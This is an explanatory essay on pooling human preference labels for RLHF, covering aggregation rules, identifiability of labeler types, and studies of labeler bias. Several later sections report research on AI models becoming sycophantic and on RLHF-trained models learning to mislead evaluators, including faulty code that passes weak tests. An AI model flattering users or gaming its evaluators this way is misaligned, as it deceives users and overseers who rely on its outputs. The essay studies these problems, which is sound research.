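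The Borda count uses ranks, so it needs no common unit. If labelers choose without noise, an answer's Borda count is the average, across people, of the share of other answers each person ranks below it. Using it is also a judgment about how much each person's preferences should count, and it is the software's default. The Borda count gives little weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

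They also proved that no method can always recover even the order of the mean rewards from pooled comparisons. The problem of units would remain even if the developer knew each person's choice probabilities exactly.

### How far the pooled result can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* sets the problem of units aside by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same α. It then asks how much average utility a method can lose. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

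D = (α/2) · (1 + e^(−α)) / (1 − e^(−α)).

Nash learning, the alternative to RLHF that can handle cyclic preferences, achieves this limit. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the paper proves an upper bound of D² if the two answers in each pair are sampled independently.

| α | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee, D | Upper bound for RLHF, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
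| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Pooling distorts the result less when labelers are noisy, because a small α puts all the reward gaps on the nearly straight middle part of the logistic curve, where averaging choices is almost the same as averaging rewards.

The lower limit comes from populations in which a minority cares a great deal about one answer. With α = 5, suppose about 20 percent of people give answer S a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest give S 0 and every other answer 0.1. Every answer then wins half its comparisons against every other. S has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but single anonymous comparisons cannot identify S.

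RLHF's worst case becomes much worse, and grows exponentially with α, when the policy may move only a limited distance from the starting model. In the paper's example, labelers mostly compare two answers with a popular third one and rarely with each other, so the fitted reward can rank the two in the wrong order. If the starting model hardly ever gives the popular answer, the policy has to choose between the other two and picks the wrong one. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under the same limit. These worst cases do not measure how much average utility a typical reward model loses.

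### What pairs hide about the mix of types

Suppose half of all labelers rank three answers ABC, from best to worst, and the other half rank them CBA. Each answer wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. The same is true if half rank them BAC and half CAB, or if no labeler has a preference and all of them guess. A reward model fitted to comparisons from any of these populations gives all three answers the same reward.

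The difference matters to anyone looking for a compromise. Nobody ranks B last in the ABC–CBA population, but half the people do in the BAC–CAB population, where the compromise is A.

Full rankings tell the two populations apart because every labeler ranks the compromise second, and the compromise is B in the ABC–CBA population and A in the BAC–CAB population. Asking labelers only for the best of the three answers is also enough, even when their choices are noisy. If each labeler's rewards are 2, 1 and 0 in her own order of preference, with α = 1, the ABC–CBA population chooses A, B and C as the best 38, 24 and 38 percent of the time, while the BAC–CAB population chooses them 24, 38 and 38 percent of the time.

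Comparisons of two pairs by the same person would also distinguish the populations. In the ABC–CBA population, anyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, whereas in the other population, anyone who picks A over B picks C over B. Separating the types therefore depends on the link between one person's choices. Halpern and colleagues note that developers commonly convert rankings into separate pairs before training, which often destroys this link.

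Several papers work out how much linked data is enough. Their assumptions differ, which explains some apparent contradictions.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes each voter by a vector of weights on the features of the options, and assumes that every vector has length one. One comparison per voter then identifies the average vector, and two identify the whole distribution of voters. One comparison cannot identify the distribution because a population split evenly between any vector and its opposite produces 50 percent on every pair. The average is identifiable, despite the impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues, because equal lengths put all voters' preference strengths on the same scale.

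Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis reached a similar conclusion for labelers who each follow a Bradley–Terry model with rewards that are linear in known features. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person identify the types under mild structural conditions. The survey also reports that Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and co-authors found that choices of the best of three answers identify essentially everything in their model, again under structural conditions.

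Raheja and Pochhi credit Qin and co-authors with the stronger claim that identifying types of labelers requires rankings of three or more answers. This is not true in general, since two pairs linked to the same labeler can be enough. It is true if "pairwise data" means pairs with no record of which labeler compared them.

Rankings of three answers are not always enough either. Zhibing Zhao, Peter Piech and Lirong Xia proved in 2016 that a mixture of two Plackett–Luce types cannot in general be identified from them, but can be from rankings of four. The models above can be identified from shorter rankings because they assume that features connect one prompt's answers to another's.

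### Asking the same person twice

A developer can also give one labeler the same pair again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a workshop paper, prove that

(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with herself) = τ/2,

where τ measures lasting disagreement. To define it, they code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and take each person's average over many repetitions. τ is the variance of these averages across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same choice probabilities and 1 if half the people always pick A and half always pick B.

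In the example with gaps of 2 and 6, two labelers disagree 49 percent of the time, but one labeler asked twice changes her answer only 14 percent of the time. If everyone mildly preferred A by 0.30, both figures would be 49 percent. Repeated labels from the same person can therefore reveal a split between labelers that cannot be detected from the 57 percent win rate alone.

Two labels per person are not enough to describe the groups, because they give only two numbers, the win rate and τ, while a model with two groups has three unknowns: the size of one group and the choice probability of each. A third label from each person would determine all three. The result also assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, given her preferences. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, τ will be too high.

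Repeating a question cannot distinguish a labeler who wavers between A and B from one who thinks they are equally good and guesses, because both change their answers half the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting labelers declare a tie or abstain identifies how common the indifferent ones are. They recommend averaging out the noise if people waver, personalising if they have lasting differences, and asking further questions if they have no strict preference. In their simulations, a rule given only anonymous pairs chose among these responses little better than chance, while a rule also given repeated labels and abstentions chose reliably. The simulated labelers followed the paper's assumptions exactly, so the results confirm the algebra but do not show how real labelers behave.

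### When rankings add nothing

If every labeler follows the same Plackett–Luce model, unlimited rankings add no information to unlimited pairwise comparisons, because the comparisons already determine the probability of every ranking. The zero point, the unit and the mixture of belief and preference therefore remain unidentified.

Rankings still save effort, since ordering four answers gives all six pairwise comparisons. They can also show that the single model is wrong. The Plackett–Luce model that fits the pairs of the ABC–CBA population gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6, but only two of them occur.

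### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Even if a developer has collected enough linked data to know that half the labelers prefer A by 2 and half prefer B by 2, the data do not show what the two groups disagree about.

Suppose a user asks what to do about an old boiler. Answer A recommends repairing it, and answer B recommends replacing it. In one town, everyone wants the cheaper option, which is worth 4 to them. Half think repair is cheaper with probability 0.75, so A is worth 3 to them and B is worth 1. The other half think the same about replacement. In another town, everyone agrees that repair is cheaper and replacement is cleaner. Half care more about cost and prefer A by 2, and the other half care more about emissions and prefer B by 2.

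Labelers in the two towns produce identical pairwise comparisons, rankings and repeated labels. If an engineer then shows everyone that repair is cheaper, all the labelers in the first town will prefer A by 4 and pick it with probability 0.982, while those in the second town will keep the same preferences and make the same choices as before.

The first town needs information, and an assistant that could check the prices should recommend repair to everybody, including the people who marked that answer as worse. Averaging their labels would make the assistant rate a right answer and a wrong one equally. Personalising would be worse, because the assistant would tell half the town to do something they would regret. In the second town, knowing the prices would not resolve the disagreement, so the developer needs a rule for aggregating preferences or a way to give different people different answers.

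Most real disagreements probably reflect differences in both values and beliefs. To separate the two, a developer has to show labelers new evidence or ask about their beliefs, just as with a single labeler. Identifying types of labelers does not replace this step, because labelers of the same type may share values, beliefs, or only the combined effect of both.

### Methods that model the differences

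Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. They tested the idea on a data set in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between the means accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model saw only helpfulness labels, 77 percent with only harmlessness labels and 53 percent with both. The method had detected the mixture without being told about it.

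They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. Another version of their method did so for 13 percent when they scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66 percent, against 68 percent for the standard model.

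The formula also shows that the method can detect disagreement only when it leaves a trace in the pair frequencies. In the ABC–CBA population, every pair splits evenly, so equal means fit the data perfectly with any standard deviations. Even when there is a trace, interpreting it relies on the assumption that scores for different answers vary independently.

More recent methods represent types directly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that alternate between estimating each labeler's type and training a separate policy for each type. Personalised reward models give each user a position in a small shared space and estimate it from a handful of her choices. Halpern and colleagues list several such models from 2025 and 2026. Both approaches use information about which labels came from the same person.

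In 2025 Halpern and three co-authors fitted a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed pair frequencies, without first grouping the labelers. Such a set preserves disagreement that a single reward would average away, but the frequencies do not determine it uniquely. For example, if labelers split evenly on every pair of answers from A, B and C, the frequencies match a set of two rewards ranking ABC and CBA, and also a set ranking BAC and CAB. A system that offered the top-ranked answer from each reward would show users A and C under the first set, and B and C under the second.

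Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, generate k answers to each prompt and let the user pick, instead of choosing one answer for everybody. They prove that a suitably trained policy can guarantee a probability of k/(k + 1) that a random user prefers at least one of the k answers to a rival system's single answer, counting ties appropriately. That is 67 percent for two answers and 80 percent for four, and no method can guarantee more in general. The users' preferences can be a mixture of Plackett–Luce types.

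RLHF and Nash learning can fail to benefit from extra answers because both may produce only the majority's favourite. If 51 percent of users prefer A and 49 percent prefer B, a policy that always gives A will lose to B for 49 percent of users, however many copies of A it offers. Cai and Zheng's policy varies its answers enough for the extra ones to be useful.

Letting users choose between the two recommendations works well in the town where people disagree about cost and emissions, but in the town where they disagree about prices, half the users would pick the one that costs them more.

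## Evidence from comparisons of language-model answers

Researchers could test any label by asking whether the labeler would still choose the same answer if she learned the truth about it. If she wouldn't, her original label rested on a mistaken belief.

The test needs a control group that labels the same pairs twice without receiving the disclosure, because people often change their choices without new information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten people repeat earlier comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons (73.9 percent where they had first called it much better, 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better). Labelers who independently picked their favourite with probability 0.8 each time would also repeat their choice 68 percent of the time, since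 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 45 percent of such labels changed after a disclosure, the disclosure would explain about 13 points, because 32 percent would be expected to change without it.

Most research on labelers does not run this test and shows only that they choose answers with some feature, such as a confident tone, more often.

### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early demonstration that tone affects perceived accuracy. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some outputs assertive and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. They collected about 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

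The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the wording was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautiously worded outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Because the researchers varied the tone themselves and compared perceived errors with actual ones, this is good evidence that tone causes mistaken beliefs.

The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality is weaker evidence about preferences, because the people who rated quality never learned which facts were wrong. Like Ruth, who enjoys a confident style for its own sake, they might have given the same ratings even if they had known. In a separate analysis of 900 outputs, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusals to answer did, either because the raters cared little about errors or because they didn't notice them.

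In later work, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*) had a language model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then inserted mistakes into one of them. Three people judged every pair. On average, they declared a tie 18 percent of the time and preferred the answer without inserted mistakes in 76.8 percent of the remaining judgments. About 63 percent of all labels were therefore right, 19 percent wrong and 18 percent undecided. A labeler who chose the answer with mistakes may have overlooked them, or may have seen them and still liked that answer better. To find out which, the researchers would have had to point out the mistakes and ask again.

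### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, then used the features to predict which answer the crowdworkers preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. The analysis shows only a correlation, since nobody asked the crowdworkers whether they thought the user was right.

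In a second experiment, which bears more directly on the question, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions, each with one answer that convincingly endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

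The crowdworkers' mistaken beliefs explain this pattern better than a preference for flattery. The answers flattered the users who held the misconceptions, who were not the crowdworkers. A preference for flattery also would not obviously depend on how difficult the misconception was. Still, the endorsing answers may have been better written, since the researchers had used a reward model to choose each one from 4,096 candidates.

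It is now more doubtful that labelers in general reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The model's verdicts matched the human majority on 92 percent of the 299 examples checked. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which labelers preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

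| Data set | Labelers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they wrote the prompt | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three data sets, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. Labelers rightly rewarded agreement with valid factual claims. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. These users wrote the prompts themselves, so they may have favoured agreement because they believed their claims or because they enjoyed the support, and the data cannot distinguish these explanations.

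Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe how a reward model could become sycophantic even if every labeler judged correctly. If most users in the data are right, labelers will usually be correct to prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. It would then reward agreement even when the user is wrong. No labeler in this case has a mistaken belief, so telling labelers the truth would not change their labels.

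### Length and formatting

People's preference for longer answers is often weaker than commonly assumed. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers averaged about 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. People also sometimes prefer the shorter, plainer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from Chatbot Arena votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting.

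Models trained on such data can have much stronger tendencies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges favoured structured answers 89.5 percent of the time and verbose ones 60.1 percent of the time. It links these tendencies to patterns in the training data.

People may prefer longer answers as a matter of taste, or because they believe longer answers are more thorough. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), a study of tools for finding and correcting ableist language, offers weak evidence that taste affects preferences. Participants judging sentence by sentence agreed with a human's work and an AI's about equally often, but overall 43.9 percent preferred the AI's work, 23.4 percent preferred the human's, and the rest had no preference. The researchers attribute the difference to style and structure. However,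 participants also rated the AI's corrections higher in six of seven surveys and the human's identification of problems higher in six of seven, so some may have preferred the AI because they valued corrections more.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two common methods that treat length purely as a bias and remove its influence made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where labelers wanted the longer answer. The paper also warns that training may then exploit other features, particularly agreement with the user and expressed confidence. *BA-DPO* (2026) cites a similar finding that reward models still prefer certain formats after correction for length.

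*One Bias After Another* (2026) separates length from correctness more cleanly, by making mathematical answers shorter or longer without changing whether they are correct. One older reward model favoured the longer versions, while some newer ones penalised them. Differences in correctness cannot explain either result. The experiment tests reward models, so it doesn't show which version a labeller would prefer.

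### Convincing mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured beliefs more directly by paying people to say whether answers were correct. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. The researchers checked the reading judgments against answers from readers without a time limit, and the programming judgments against a full set of software tests. Each task had 250 questions, and they compared people's judgments of the same model before and after RLHF.

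| Task and source of the training reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading; Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests per program | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts, so anyone who learned that their verdict was wrong would have wanted to change it. The experiment therefore measures mistaken beliefs with little influence from taste, but it doesn't show how much those beliefs would have affected people's choices if they had been picking the answer they liked better.

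The size of the increase is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so the policy could still learn to give convincing answers even though it could hardly learn to give correct ones. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared.

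They reran only the version with Chatbot Arena preferences and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes people's judgments this much worse. It has less bearing on the error rates before RLHF, which were already high. People's judgments were wrong about 40% of the time, when guessing between the two options would have been wrong 50% of the time.

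### Asking again after the truth comes out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) came closest to testing whether people change their judgments when they learn the truth. They gave 200 online participants a shopping task with a fixed requirement, such as buying a television with 8K resolution. Participants questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

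Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on feedback given before the outcome was known. The other half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. (In both cases, a language model had supplied the training feedback in place of people.)

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
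| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. The researchers had assigned the requirement, so participants had the same goal throughout, and the drop in one group's ratings most likely reflects a corrected belief. The other group's ratings stayed stable, which suggests that being asked twice does not by itself make people rate more harshly, although that group also received more favourable information.

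The design still does not measure participants' own tastes. Participants were pursuing the researchers' goal, so their ratings are weak evidence of how much they themselves care about a product's features or a chatbot's manner. Each participant also rated only one chatbot and never compared two answers. The second question asked about long-term satisfaction, so both the wording and the information changed.

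The next table compares the main experiments by what they could reveal.

| Study | What people gave | Did researchers know the truth? | Did people learn it and answer again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, analysis of features | Preferences | No | No |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Preferences | Estimated by a language model | No |
| Hosking and colleagues | Error marks and quality ratings, from separate groups | Yes, for a sample | No |
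| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Preferences | Yes | No |
| Findeis and colleagues | Preferences | Yes | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Judgments of correctness | Yes | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Satisfaction ratings | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can find only correlations between labels and features of the answers unless they know which claims are true. Knowing this lets them count the labels that favour a worse answer, but they need a second label from each labeler to learn how many of those the labeler would take back. A stronger experiment would use ordinary pairs of answers, tell a random half of the labelers which claims are false, and have everyone choose again.

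### Asking about correctness separately

A simpler approach is to ask labelers which answer is more accurate as well as which they prefer. This works only if they can judge the two separately. Hosking and colleagues tested this by sometimes showing crowdworkers an output that a model had written for a different prompt. Although these outputs were irrelevant, they were no less factual than when paired with their original prompts. Crowdworkers still marked them as containing more factual errors and contradictions. They seem to have let a poor overall impression affect their other judgments.

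People can do better on some tasks. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two annotators compared mathematical proofs on five qualities. They regularly preferred one proof on some qualities and the other proof on the rest, and in clear cases they agreed on all five. But the clear cases were hand-picked, and people who can judge proofs are unlikely to be typical crowdworkers.

Asking labelers for their confidence as well would show how strongly they hold their beliefs, provided they have a reason to report it honestly. The payments in Wen and colleagues' programming task instead rewarded overstating it. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75 percent confidence, a wrong one paid $1 and $2 respectively, and answering "unsure" paid $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75 percent confidence, and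 $2 from honestly answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the reported confidence as probabilities. Some payment rules do make honest reporting the best strategy, and a developer who wants to use confidence to separate belief from preference would need one.

### Sources, tools and experts

Supplying a source doesn't guarantee that labelers will use it. Wen and colleagues gave their readers the relevant passage but only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked labelers' mouse movements and found that labelers re-read an answer in about half of all trials and rarely went back to the prompt. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between labelers, but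 agreement doesn't show that their judgments were accurate.

In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared pairs of answers while they could see the source material. They rated 39 of the 96 pairs equal. In 41 of the other 57 (72 percent, confidence interval 59 to 82 percent), they preferred the answer that a language model had scored higher for correctness.

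Findeis and colleagues gave web search to language-model judges instead. On the answers with planted mistakes, it raised GPT-4o's agreement with the truth from 63 to 81 percent with a simple prompt, but only from 78 to 80 percent with a detailed one. The detailed prompt alone therefore achieved most of the gain. The tools also accounted for most of the computing cost and did not help on every task.

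Expertise helps most when evaluators also have time to use it. The students who judged programs had relevant training and could run their own tests, yet almost a third of their verdicts were wrong even before RLHF. Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowdworkers had missed, but they had to check the outputs carefully themselves, which few developers could do for a whole training set.

A developer who already has the right answer can show it to labelers. In a check of its results, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators with science or engineering degrees the reference answer and told them to put correctness first. They could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. This should remove most mistakes about correctness, but it also tells annotators what to prefer. Even if Ruth knew that only the hedged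 summary was correct, she would pick the confident one 43 percent of the time. She could not do so under this rule, so the developer would not learn how much style matters to her.

### Replacing judgment with a check

For some tasks, software can test correctness without human judgment. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness instead of imitated human judgment, the models got more answers right, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison by instructing a model to endorse misconceptions and selecting the best of 4,096 answers for the hardest ones. When they selected answers with the reward model used to train the assistant Claude 2, about 75 percent were still sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about 25 percent were sycophantic, because the model had produced hardly any truthful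 answers for some misconceptions.

An incomplete automatic check can miss the same errors as a person. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, an automatic reward gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests, because human evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. The trained model produced faulty programs that passed every test its evaluators thought of. Its code was also harder to read, which made people rely on those tests even more.

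Checking answers for correctness can make labelers' taste easier to measure, although the checks don't measure taste themselves. If a developer first discards the wrong answers and tells labelers that the rest are correct, a preference among the remaining answers cannot come from a mistaken belief about which is right. It can still come from other beliefs, such as which answer will be easier to follow.

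Where no check exists, Liang and colleagues' method of simulating the outcome may substitute for one. In their human study, a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price, no purchase scored 0, and an unsuitable purchase scored −1. Participants averaged 0.43 with the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes and −0.16 with the other chatbot. The simulation needs a plausible model of what users will do and what will result, which is easier to build for a purchase with listed features than for career advice.

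### Whether the questions change the preference

All the designs that break a judgment into parts may alter what they measure. Suppose that asking Ruth about correctness makes her think harder about it, so that a correct summary is now worth 2 to her instead of 1. Her reward gap rises from 1 to 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 = 1.3, and she picks the confident summary 78.6 percent of the time instead of 73.1. The developer could measure her new weight on correctness perfectly and still be wrong about how she chooses when she isn't asked about correctness.

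The evidence for this objection is indirect. Hosking and colleagues report that their annotators were primed, meaning earlier material influenced later judgments. The ableist-language study shows a related problem, since participants' judgments of single sentences would not have predicted their clear overall preference for the AI. Disclosure raises the same concern as the videos in the driving study.

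Hosking and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using separate groups, so the people who rate overall quality never see the list of errors. But the data then cannot link a person's preference to her own beliefs. A developer could instead randomise the order, so that half the labelers choose an answer before judging correctness and the other half choose afterwards. If the two halves choose differently, the questions have affected labelers' choices. The difference would not show whether the questions made labelers care more about correctness or just led them to check facts they would otherwise have skipped, and only the first is a change in preference.
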